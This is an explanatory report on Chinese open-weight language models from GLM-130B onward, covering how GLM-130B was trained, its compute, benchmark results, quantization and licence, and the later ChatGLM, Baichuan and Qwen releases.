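# Chinese Open-Weight Language Models from GLM-130B Onward and the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities

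## What open weights are, and Chinese language models before August 2022

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In August 2022, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a company founded by Tsinghua researchers, released GLM-130B, an open-weight model with 130 billion parameters and test scores close to those of OpenAI's GPT-3. More than a dozen Chinese open-weight models followed in 2023, and by 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, is still among the leaders. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, lists Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

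### Weights, and what a download gives

A language model takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions that use numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. After training, the weights are saved as a file. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which is far too much for a home computer, but a server with several data-centre chips can hold them.

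Someone who uses a closed model such as ChatGPT types in text and gets text back, without access to its weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe the problems this creates for scientists. The provider can change the model without notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. The provider may also add hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so an outsider can't tell which part of the system produced an answer. Users of a chat service also see only the words the model produces, not the probabilities it assigned to them.

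A person who has the weights avoids these problems. They can keep one version for as long as they like, run it without the provider's filters, read the full probabilities and inspect the model's internal calculations. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small data set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of adapting models to minority languages and medical note-taking, and notes that sensitive data can stay on the user's own machine. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer has to use the provider's computers and follow its rules.

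The same access lets a user train away a model's refusals, and nobody can revoke that access. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", although people often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition of open-source AI that requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. This definition is influential, but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026)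 finds no single agreed one. Most downloadable models fall well short of the Initiative's definition. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without training code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can't reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data.

### Frontier, lag and diffusion

The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. A model's lag is the time between the frontier first reaching some level of performance and that model reaching it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from late 2022, reports that DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3's results, but that the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could obtain took 23 months. The lag for open-weight models is now much shorter, though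 it evidently depends on what is measured. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months on its general index, and in October at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the few organisations that first had it to others. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, counts trained models, code, data sets and ideas among the things that can spread, and distinguishes publication from replication (copying a known design), incremental research and independent discovery. People use the word for quite different abilities, though. When Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, spoke of "model diffusion" in 2021, he meant the growing number of states and companies that were building systems like GPT-3, which is a different ability from the one gained by downloading a model file.

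Using a language model, adapting it and training a new one differ enormously in cost. Rethink Priorities estimated that running one copy of a GPT-3-sized model for a day, long enough to generate 150 million words, would cost about $240 in computing, and that one very good computer science graduate could set it up within three months. Adapting a model takes the weights (or a provider's permission), a modest data set and some further training. Rethink Priorities estimated that training from scratch cost $49 million in computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts, and $6 million for Meta's replication two years later, with core teams of 25 and 11 people respectively. By late 2022, hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model independently, but the organisations that had trained one were nearly all machine-learning companies with more than $10 million in capital, or their partners.

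So publishing a model's weights lets anyone with suitable hardware both use and adapt it. It does not give them the training data, the computing cluster or the team behind the model. Much of the argument over open weights is about whether publication helps people acquire those indirectly, which is harder to answer.

### GPT-3 and the open models of 2022

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, but not in China. According to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), this caused anxiety there. An expert at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored institute, warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. The developers of GLM-130B at Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) gave a similar reason for their project, saying that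 GPT-3 was "not available to most people in the world".

Rethink Priorities found nine GPT-3-like models that various groups had built before May 2022, none of which had widely accessible weights. Two Western projects then changed that within a few months.

The first came from Meta. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, described a family of models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which copied GPT-3's size and design. It roughly matched GPT-3 on most standard tests, but did worse on a few and produced toxic text more often. Meta made the models up to 66 billion parameters available to anyone. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for the weights of OPT-175B, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Zhang and colleagues wanted outsiders to measure the model's faults before anyone built products on it,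 and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They also published the training logbook, which recorded hardware failures and restarts and was arguably as useful as the weights to people who wanted to build their own models.

BigScience, an open collaboration for which more than 1,200 people registered, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, using 384 Nvidia chips for about three and a half months. The model covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022), anyone may have the weights free of charge, but 13 clauses in the licence forbid particular harmful uses. The terms also apply to models that others derive from BLOOM by fine-tuning or distillation (training a new model on BLOOM's outputs). Because users promise to follow these clauses, BigScience has grounds for complaint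 after a misuse, but it has no technical means to prevent one.

Le Scao and colleagues also say that before BigScience, the volunteer collective EleutherAI was the only non-corporate organisation outside China developing large language models.

### Twenty-six Chinese models

Ding and Xiao, two political scientists, published the first detailed English-language study of these models in April 2023 through the Centre for the Governance of AI. They picked 26 large pre-trained models from 2020 to 2022, aiming for the most significant by parameter count and training compute, and recorded who built each one, who funded it, what data and chips it used, how it scored and who could use it. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and read discussions on Chinese social media. The sample includes image and video generators and a 345-million-parameter model trained on one chip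 in a few minutes, so its totals describe Chinese AI research in general more than rivals to GPT-3.

The state played a prominent role. BAAI, which the science ministry and the Beijing authorities sponsor, helped develop nine of the 26 models, and Tsinghua helped develop eight. The city gave BAAI 340 million yuan (about $53 million) in 2018 and 2019 alone, according to VentureBeat's *China's massive multimodal model highlights AI research gap*. Zhejiang Lab, a joint venture of a provincial government, a university and the company Alibaba, worked on another very large model. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen lent computing power to the search company Baidu. Ding and Xiao see this as a turn from the usual small research grants towards "big science", in which a public institute gathers the people and machines in one place. Pooling resources in this way suits models whose main cost is computing.

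Most of the machines ran on American chips. Only three of the 26 projects reported using no Nvidia processors, and that count is slightly uncertain. The study's three examples include Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which ran partly on Nvidia chips, and omit Zidong Taichu, another model in the sample, which ran on Huawei chips. Swapping the two leaves the total at three, but several other projects didn't specify their hardware. The clearest exception is Huawei's own model, for which *PanGu-α* (2021) reports a cluster of 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910 processors.

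Computing power was also scarce, and some teams stopped training early. Huawei stopped training its largest PanGu-α model after 40 billion tokens, about a ninth of what BLOOM later processed. The team had collected 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text, so a lack of data was probably not the reason. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days on 128 Nvidia chips but cut that to 35 days. The table gives the figures that Ding and Xiao collected, in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

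| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | about 3,634 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | 796 |
| PLUG | Alibaba | 27 billion | about 427 |

By the end of 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3, Baidu and the server maker Inspur had matched the amount of computation OpenAI used to train it. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained with about a fifth of the computation.

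Few outsiders could try these models. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao found four publicly accessible offerings and applied for all of them: Inspur's Yuan 1.0, BAAI's WuDao platform, Baidu's Wenxin platform and GLM-130B. This count must exclude image and video models, because the study describes two of those as open source. Applicants for Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B were asked for their background and intended use. Worries about misuse probably contributed to the restrictions. The developers of Alibaba's M6-10T, for instance, recommended limiting access to models whose training data went beyond the common public datasets.

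### WuDao 2.0 and the trouble with counting parameters

With so little access, observers judged Chinese models by the developers' announcements, which always gave the parameter count. In June 2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* called it the world's largest natural-language model. VentureBeat took the release as a sign of how much work the United States had to do to close the gap with other powers.

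Ding and Xiao point out that WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models for text, images, and both together, although press reports described a single system that could do everything from writing to protein folding. Its benchmark results were not necessarily comparable with GPT-3's, because the teams may have worded their test prompts differently. No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could not check what it could do.

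The parameter counts of GPT-3 and the big WuDao model are also not directly comparable. GPT-3 is a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. WuDao was a mixture of experts, in which a small "gating" network selected only some of many parallel blocks of weights for each piece of input. Tsinghua KEG, whose members helped to build WuDao, later said they had started with a dense model of only 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts. They added that such models perform worse than dense ones of the same total size. Adding experts can greatly increase the parameter count with relatively little computation. Alibaba trained M6-10T, which had ten trillion parameters, for ten days on 512 Nvidia chips.

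Even for dense models, parameter count was a poor guide to performance. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that the amount of training text may matter as much as the number of parameters, and by that standard PanGu-α was badly undertrained. This result weakens one of Ding and Xiao's two arguments that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones, because that argument uses parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance. Their other argument, which relies on English-language test scores, is stronger. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for example, set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. But many of the 26 models worked only in Chinese and were tested only in Chinese. With published weights, outsiders could run their own tests to settle how the models compared.

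People disagree about the other effects of publishing weights. Some expect it to spread research, competition and independence from a few American companies, others expect it to give dangerous abilities to people no one can monitor, and a third group worries mainly about models from China. They disagree partly about facts: how far open models trail the frontier, whether downloading a model helps anyone build the next one or only run the last one, whether safeguards survive once strangers can retrain the model, and whether governments or developers could slow the spread if they wanted to. They also disagree about how to judge a release. Many would look at its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small risk, can still add up to a large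 one.

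## GLM-130B: how it was built, what it scored and who could run it

Tsinghua KEG first described the model publicly in *GLM-130B* (4 August 2022), a blog post with a download link. Zeng, Liu and colleagues gave a much fuller account, including the many failed attempts, in the paper *GLM-130B* (October 2022).

The group had the idea in December 2021, but at first no organisation wanted to pay for such a large project and then give the result away. The first attempt, in January 2022, used a small set of donated chips and ran into hardware failures and software bugs. In the spring the team adapted its training code to several kinds of chip, including the Chinese-designed Huawei Ascend 910, Hygon DCU and Sunway. Zhipu offered enough computing power on 26 April. Training ran from 6 May to 3 July on 96 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. The project's student leaders, Aohan Zeng and Xiao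 Liu, did part of the work as interns at Zhipu.

### Filling in blanks

GLM-130B learned mostly by filling in blanks, whereas GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token from the text before it. Tsinghua researchers had introduced the blank-filling method with an earlier, smaller General Language Model (GLM). The training program replaces one or more stretches of a passage with a marker each, and the model reconstructs the missing text one token at a time.

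The two methods differ in what the model can read while it does this. Both models are transformers, networks that use a step called attention to add information from other tokens to each token's representation. In GPT-3, a token can draw only on the tokens to its left. In GLM-130B, each token of the visible text can draw on the visible tokens on both sides, and only the text the model is generating follows the left-to-right rule. A sentence in zai-org's *GLM-130B*, the model's code repository, shows why this can help. It describes the computer scientist Andrew Ng as an adjunct professor at a university whose name is blank, and then mentions "its Stanford AI Lab". A model that reads only the text before the blank can't use that clue.

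The blanks came in two kinds. In 30% of the training sequences, the program removed short spans, usually a few tokens long and totaling 15% of the text, to teach the model to fill gaps. In the other 70%, it removed everything after a random point, to teach the model to continue a text, as GPT-3 does. Users choose between the two modes by putting one of two markers in the prompt.

Blank-filling accounted for 95% of the training tokens. The other 5% came from 74 data sets of tasks phrased as instructions with answers, such as summarising an article, judging whether a review is positive or extracting names from a text. Developers at the time usually added such data after pre-training, by fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues mixed it into pre-training instead, hoping to improve the model's response to instructions without harming its general abilities.

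GLM-130B's developers mistakenly included in this part of the data a group of data sets that an earlier project had reserved for testing, and left out the information-extraction data. They noticed after about 23,000 training steps, roughly half of the run, and continued with the correct data.

Retraining the full model without each ingredient would have cost too much, so the team tested the ingredients on a 10-billion-parameter version. The blank-filling method with two-way attention accounted for 90% of the improvement on MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice test, and 73% of the improvement on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The instruction data mattered more for tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and it lowered scores on some data sets.

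Training covered 400 billion tokens, about half English and half Chinese. The English text came from the Pile, a public 1.2-terabyte collection. The Chinese text came from WuDaoCorpora, which BAAI assembled, and from 250 gigabytes of forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer pages that the team collected.

### Why 130 billion parameters and 70 layers

The team chose the model's size so that it could run on a single server with eight A100 chips of 40 gigabytes each, or 320 gigabytes in total. At two bytes per weight, 130 billion weights take up 260 gigabytes, which leaves some room for intermediate results. OPT-175B and BLOOM, at 350 gigabytes or more, needed the more expensive version of the server with twice the memory.

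The GLM-130B team copied GPT-3's width, so a list of 12,288 numbers represents each token inside the network. A layer of this width has about 12 × 12,288² ≈ 1.8 billion weights, so the model's 70 layers have about 127 billion. Most of the remaining weights are in the embedding table, which stores one such list for each of the 150,000 vocabulary entries.

The model has 70 layers because of how the team divided the work among the chips. Training takes much more memory than running a finished model, because each chip also has to store gradients (the corrections to be made to the weights) and other records. The team therefore split every layer across four chips and arranged the layers in a pipeline of eight stages, so one copy of the model occupied 32 chips. Eight stages of nine layers make 72, but the first and last stages also had to hold embeddings, so the team removed one layer from each.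 The 768 chips held 24 copies, which worked on different text at the same time.

A pipeline wastes some time because the later stages have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and the earlier stages run out of work at the end. With *p* stages and *m* pieces of work, the idle share is

(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1).

Each training step used 4,224 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 176 sequences per copy. With *p* = 8 and *m* = 176, the idle share is 7/183, or 3.8%.

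### Training collapses and two remedies

The hardest problem was keeping training stable. A model's prediction error normally falls slowly during training, but in very large models it can suddenly shoot up and never come back down. Zeng and colleagues report more than 30 failed trials at this scale before the final run. Meta's OPT team and the BigScience collaboration had the same trouble.

Much of the trouble came from number formats. To save time and memory, the team did most calculations with 16-bit numbers, in a format that cannot hold values above 65,504. Some values inside a large network grow past that limit. BigScience used a different 16-bit format with a much wider range for BLOOM. Zeng and colleagues decided against it because it took about 15% more memory in their tests and because older chips such as Nvidia's V100 do not support it, which would have limited who could use the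 model.

Their first remedy, DeepNorm, changes how the network combines the output of each layer with its input. A layer takes an input *x*, calculates some function *f*(*x*) and adds the two. In the usual design, nothing rescales this running sum from one layer to the next, so the values can become extremely large in the deeper layers. An older design rescales the sum after every layer, which keeps it within bounds, but it also failed in the team's trials. DeepNorm rescales the sum too, but first gives the input more weight:

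output = LayerNorm(√(2*N*) · *x* + *f*(*x*)),

where *N* is the number of layers and LayerNorm is the rescaling step. With 70 layers, √(2*N*) is about 11.8. Each layer therefore changes its input only slightly at the start of training, and 70 small changes are less likely to add up to an explosion. The method also divides the starting values of some weights in each layer by the same 11.8. Separately, the team switched to 32-bit numbers for one step of the attention calculation, where the values had been overflowing.

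The other remedy concerned the embedding table. The team noticed that a collapse usually came a few steps after a spike in the gradients, and that the spike usually started in the embedding table. Early in training, the gradients there were often orders of magnitude larger than in other layers. Researchers working on image models had solved a similar problem by freezing the corresponding layer, but a language model has to learn its embeddings. So the team let only part of the gradient through. If *e* is a token's embedding, the program replaces it with

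*e* → α · *e* + (1 − α) · stop(*e*), with α = 0.1.

The function stop(*e*) has the same value as *e*, but no gradient passes through it. The embedding stays the same, because 0.1*e* + 0.9*e* = *e*, but only a tenth of the gradient reaches the table. The change takes one line of code and adds almost no computing time. BigScience had dealt with unstable embeddings by adding a normalisation step, but found that this made the model worse at tasks given without examples.

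In the final run, the prediction error diverged only three times, all late in training, and shrinking the gradient further fixed it each time. Hardware failures interrupted the run much more often.

### How much computation it took

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token: about two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. For GLM-130B this gives

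6 × (1.3 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

GPT-3's 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days come to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so training the two models took almost the same amount of computation. GLM-130B had fewer parameters but processed more text. According to slides by Tsinghua KEG (2023), GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and GLM-130B on 200 billion in each language.

The hardware gives an independent check. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations of this kind per second, and Zeng and colleagues report that they used 32.5% of this maximum. (The figure is 43.3% if one includes results that the chips calculated twice to save memory.) From 6 May to 3 July is 58 days, or about 5 million seconds, so

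768 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.325 × (5.0 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is a quarter more than the first estimate. At the reported speed, training on 400 billion tokens would have taken about 46 days, and the hardware failures and restarts could easily account for the other 12 days. The lower figure is the better estimate of the computation used to train the model, and the higher one is closer to the amount the team had to reserve.

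The final run used 768 chips for 58 days, or about 1.07 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $2.1 million, or half that at $1. These estimates exclude the failed trials, the earlier work on other chips and salaries. Zhipu donated the computing for the final run, so the team never paid a market price.

Ding and Xiao list a much lower figure, 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, next to the description "96 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 2 months". They probably mistook the 96 servers, which had eight GPUs each, for 96 GPUs. Running 96 GPUs for 60 days at 30% of their maximum speed gives 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, close to their figure, and multiplying that by eight gives a total in line with the estimates above. The lower figure makes GLM-130B look as if it reached GPT-3's level with about a seventh of the computation.

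Zeng and colleagues also report that training consumed 442.4 megawatt-hours of electricity and released 257 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about half of an outside estimate for GPT-3. The electricity figure equals 768 chips times 400 watts times 60 days, so it appears to have been calculated from the chips' rated power. If so, it leaves out the electricity used by cooling and the rest of the servers.

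### What it scored

The developers' own comparisons mostly support their claim that GLM-130B was at least as good as GPT-3, although results vary a lot between tests. "GPT-3" here means the original 2020 model. By August 2022 OpenAI was already selling a much better version, text-davinci-002. PaLM, in the last column, is a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 | PaLM |
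|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 44.8 | 43.9 | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 80.2 | 76.2 | – |
| BIG-bench-lite, no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| BIG-bench-lite, one example | 14.9 | 11.3 | 37.8 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 | – |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 11.7 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Winograd273 (resolving pronouns) | 84.3 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

The MMLU result is best read as a tie. The gap is only 0.9 points, and on a test of about 14,000 questions, chance alone could easily move each score up or down by 0.4 points. Zeng and colleagues also took GPT-3's score from an earlier paper instead of running the model themselves. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) warns that MMLU results from different evaluations are hard to compare because small differences in procedure can change scores considerably. Both scores were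 also low, since guessing among the four options gives 25%. GLM-130B answered 67% of questions correctly in both marketing and world history, but only 24% in abstract algebra.

GLM-130B matched GPT-3 on MMLU after training on roughly 300 billion tokens. It was still improving when the team's 60 days on the cluster ended, so more training would probably have helped.

Two-way attention helped GLM-130B most on LAMBADA, where it scored 80.2%. This was a record for models working without examples, and it beat PaLM, which is four times as large. When the team restricted GLM-130B to left-to-right attention, its score was only comparable to those of GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The task, however, is to supply the missing last word of a passage, which is very close to what GLM-130B was trained to do.

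BIG-bench-lite is a set of 24 unusual tasks, including logic puzzles and guessing films from emoji, with scores adjusted so that zero is roughly chance. GLM-130B's average score was about five points higher than PaLM's when neither model got any worked examples. About four of those points came from a single task, checking claims against evidence, on which GLM-130B scored 72 and PaLM scored −29. That task resembles the text-inference exercises in GLM-130B's instruction data, which probably helped.

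With one example, PaLM's score rose to 37.8, clearly above GLM-130B's, which hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that two-way attention may already have brought GLM-130B close to the best a model of its size could do, or that the instruction data, which contained no worked examples, may have trained it to work without them. They attribute PaLM's gain partly to better and more varied training data.

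GLM-130B was also worse than GPT-3 at recalling facts without looking them up. The team suspects that 200 billion English tokens were too few for the model to memorise such facts.

The team compared GLM-130B on Chinese tasks with Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters. GLM-130B did better on all 12 tasks tested, by an average of 24 percentage points on seven tasks from one benchmark and 13 points on five from another. The team had not yet run the remaining tasks in either benchmark. The largest leads were on two reading-comprehension tasks, which again suit a model trained to fill in missing text.

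### What Stanford found

In November 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published an independent test of 30 models from 12 organisations, in which GLM-130B was the only Chinese model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), ran every model on the same tasks with the same prompts. Before this, the average model had results on only 18% of HELM's main tasks, often obtained under different conditions.

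GLM-130B was among the ten most accurate models, along with GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM. OPT-175B was the most accurate open model overall. GLM-130B ranked slightly below it on accuracy but above it on robustness, which measures how well a model performs when the text contains typing errors or similar changes. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was far ahead of all of them, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy. The company had trained it further to follow instructions, and Liang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training explains much of the gap.

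The developers drew a favourable but fair conclusion. On slides about HELM, Tsinghua KEG described GLM-130B's accuracy as level with GPT-3's, and its robustness and calibration as among the better results. (A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a 70% probability to its answer.)

GLM-130B's best result was on IMDB, a test of whether a film review is positive or negative, where it scored 95.5%, the highest of all 30 models. The score is weaker evidence of its ability than it seems, because its instruction data included IMDB, as well as BoolQ, a reading test, and both of HELM's summarisation data sets. HELM also had a harder version of IMDB, in which people had edited the reviews so that the right answer changed. On that version, GLM-130B's accuracy fell to 86.9%, one of the largest drops among the models, evidently because it had relied partly on surface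 features of the reviews.

HELM's tasks were also all in English, so they did not measure what GLM-130B had learned from the Chinese half of its training text. The researchers skipped some tasks for GLM-130B and four other models because they could not obtain the probabilities those tasks require. HELM still supports the general claim that GLM-130B was in the same class as the original GPT-3, without relying on tests chosen by the model's developers.

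### From 260 gigabytes to 70

An eight-chip A100 server was still far beyond most people's reach. Tsinghua KEG had said in August that it wanted the model to run on servers with RTX 3090 cards, which Nvidia sells mainly to gamers. The team achieved this within weeks by quantizing the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and published the compressed version on 24 August 2022.

Storing every weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the model from 260 gigabytes to 65. The actual figure is about 70, because the team left the embeddings and a few other parts at 16 bits.

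| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 260 GB | 8 × A100 (320 GB) |
| 8 | 130 GB | 8 × RTX 3090 (192 GB) |
| 4 | about 70 GB | 4 × RTX 3090 (96 GB) or 8 × RTX 2080 Ti (88 GB) |

It is difficult to do this without damaging the model. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and the team's method uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. For each group of weights, the program finds the largest absolute value, divides it by 7 to get a step size, and rounds every weight to the nearest whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.35, the step is 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 2 steps, or 0.10. But if the group also contains a single weight of 3.5, the step becomes 0.5, and 0.12 is rounded to zero. A few very large weights can therefore wipe out the information in the rest of their group.

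GLM-130B had few such outliers. At 4 bits, its accuracy on LAMBADA fell only from 80.2% to 79.5%, and its MMLU score did not fall. When Zeng and colleagues compressed BLOOM to 4 bits, its LAMBADA accuracy fell from 64% to at best 48%. They found that some of BLOOM's layers had much more widely spread weights, and suggest that GLM-130B's blank-filling method explains the difference. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the two models also differed in data, design and training.

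The team kept the intermediate results that pass between layers at 16 bits, because about 30% of their dimensions contained extreme values and ignoring these would have damaged the model. The program converts the compressed weights back to 16 bits just before each calculation, which takes a little extra time.

On four RTX 3090 cards, the compressed model produced about 16 tokens per second, roughly half the speed of the full model on eight A100s. A university group or a well-equipped hobbyist could thus run a model of GPT-3's class on one machine. Fine-tuning still took much more hardware, and the team spread the model's weights over 32 chips to do it. Adjusting all the weights also made the model overfit (do well on the training examples but badly on new ones) within a single pass through the data. A method that trained 0.1% to 3% as many parameters worked better.

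### Logs, failures and code

Besides the weights, the team published its training code, settings, complete training notes and training logs. It also released software for faster text generation and scripts to repeat its evaluations on more than 30 tasks, which zai-org says takes about half a day on one A100 server.

The paper's appendix lists what went wrong month by month. In January, hardware failed so often that the team had to test the machines before every run. In April, a week-long trial collapsed because a bug had paired input text with the wrong answers. The list also includes ideas that did not help, such as lowering the learning rate to save one of the failing designs. Like Meta's logbook for OPT, the list could help other groups avoid failures that set the team back days or weeks. The materials the team listed as released do not include the 250 gigabytes of Chinese text it had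 collected itself.

### The application form and the licence

Zeng and colleagues wrote that they wanted a model that "anyone, anywhere can download", and argued that wide access would help researchers study and reduce the harms of language models. In practice, people who wanted the weights had to fill in a form about their background and purpose and agree to a licence. This was stricter than BLOOM's open download, but probably easier to get through than Meta's procedure for OPT-175B. Zeng and colleagues said their own applications for it had gone unanswered for months.

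The code is under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. The weights have a separate, much narrower licence, *The GLM-130B License* by the GLM-130B Model Team, which permits only "non-commercial research purposes". It prohibits commercial, military and illegal uses of the weights and of any model derived from them. Users may not transfer their rights or grant them to others, and the team can revoke the permission.

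Users must also not do anything with the model that "may undermine China's national security and national unity", harm the public interest or infringe people's rights. The licence does not define these terms. Chinese law governs the licence, and disputes go to the People's Court of Haidian, the district of Beijing where Tsinghua is. A foreign researcher who used GLM-130B to study Taiwanese politics, for example, could not be sure of complying, although suing them would be difficult.

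GLM-130B was therefore not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, although its developers used the term. Zeng and colleagues suggest in the paper that small companies could benefit from running GLM-130B on their own hardware instead of paying for access to a closed model, and from fine-tuning it on their customer-service records. But the licence that came with the weights banned commercial use, so a company could not legally do either for its business.

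## The Chinese open models of 2023 and their debt to Llama

After releasing GLM-130B, Tsinghua and Zhipu began training it to follow instructions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the developers decided to turn their model into a chat assistant, according to Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM*. They fine-tuned it on example questions and answers, most of which they wrote themselves. They also started work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, they opened a website where people could talk to the resulting model, ChatGLM-130B. They kept its weights private but published those of a much smaller model, ChatGLM-6B, the same day.

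### A model for one graphics card

ChatGLM-6B has 6.2 billion parameters, and its 4-bit version runs in 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to its download page, *ChatGLM-6B*, by THUDM, the name under which the Tsinghua group published its models. Many gaming cards have that much memory, whereas even the compressed GLM-130B needed four expensive cards.

The team also wanted a model small enough for quick experiments. Training ChatGLM-6B on one trillion tokens took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighth of GLM-130B's total, so the cluster that trained GLM-130B could have trained it in less than six days. The team had trained a second generation from scratch by June 2023 and a third by October.

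ChatGLM-6B spread much faster than the larger GLM-130B. Dong reports in the May 2023 slides *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* ("From the 100-billion-scale model GLM-130B to ChatGLM") that more than 1,000 institutions in 60 countries requested GLM-130B between August 2022 and March 2023. ChatGLM-6B had two million downloads by 25 May, ten weeks after its release. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since one institution can have many users and one user can download a model many times, but the difference is too big for that to explain it.

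Hardware was probably the main reason. ChatGLM-6B was also easier to get, because anyone could download it with a single command. It was easier to use, too, because it answered questions, whereas GLM-130B only continued texts or filled in blanks. ChatGLM-6B also came out when ChatGPT had made many people curious about chatbots but was hard to access from China.

People did not choose ChatGLM-6B for its test scores. It scored 25.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, compared with 44.8% for GLM-130B. The real gap was probably smaller. Zeng and colleagues report that the second generation, ChatGLM2-6B, scored 45.2%, a 23% improvement over the first, which implies that ChatGLM-6B scored about 37%. The 25.2% figure may be the result of answers in the wrong format, which would also explain why the model scored exactly zero on a programming test and a set of hard reasoning tasks. The third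 generation reached 61.4%, well above GLM-130B, with about a twentieth of that model's parameters.

### The other releases

The start-up Baichuan released its second set of models in September 2023. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) complain in *Baichuan 2* that most open models were built mainly for English. Meta, for example, took two thirds of the training text for its first Llama models from a public web archive, keeping only the English pages. Baichuan trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as for its first models. It used 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips, and at the speed it reports, training the larger model would have taken about 13 days.

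Shanghai AI Laboratory had by then released InternLM in versions with 7 and 20 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen series covered the widest range of sizes. The company released Qwen-7B on 3 August, Qwen-14B on 25 September, and both Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-72B on 30 November. According to Qwen's code repository, the smallest model needs 2.9 gigabytes of graphics memory when quantized to 4 bits, and the largest needs 49.

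Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) mixed instruction data into Qwen's pre-training, a less common practice that GLM-130B had used earlier. Their *Qwen Technical Report* cites the GLM-130B paper as evidence that this helps. They took more care than GLM-130B's developers to avoid overlap with the tests, and removed any instruction example that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test they reported.

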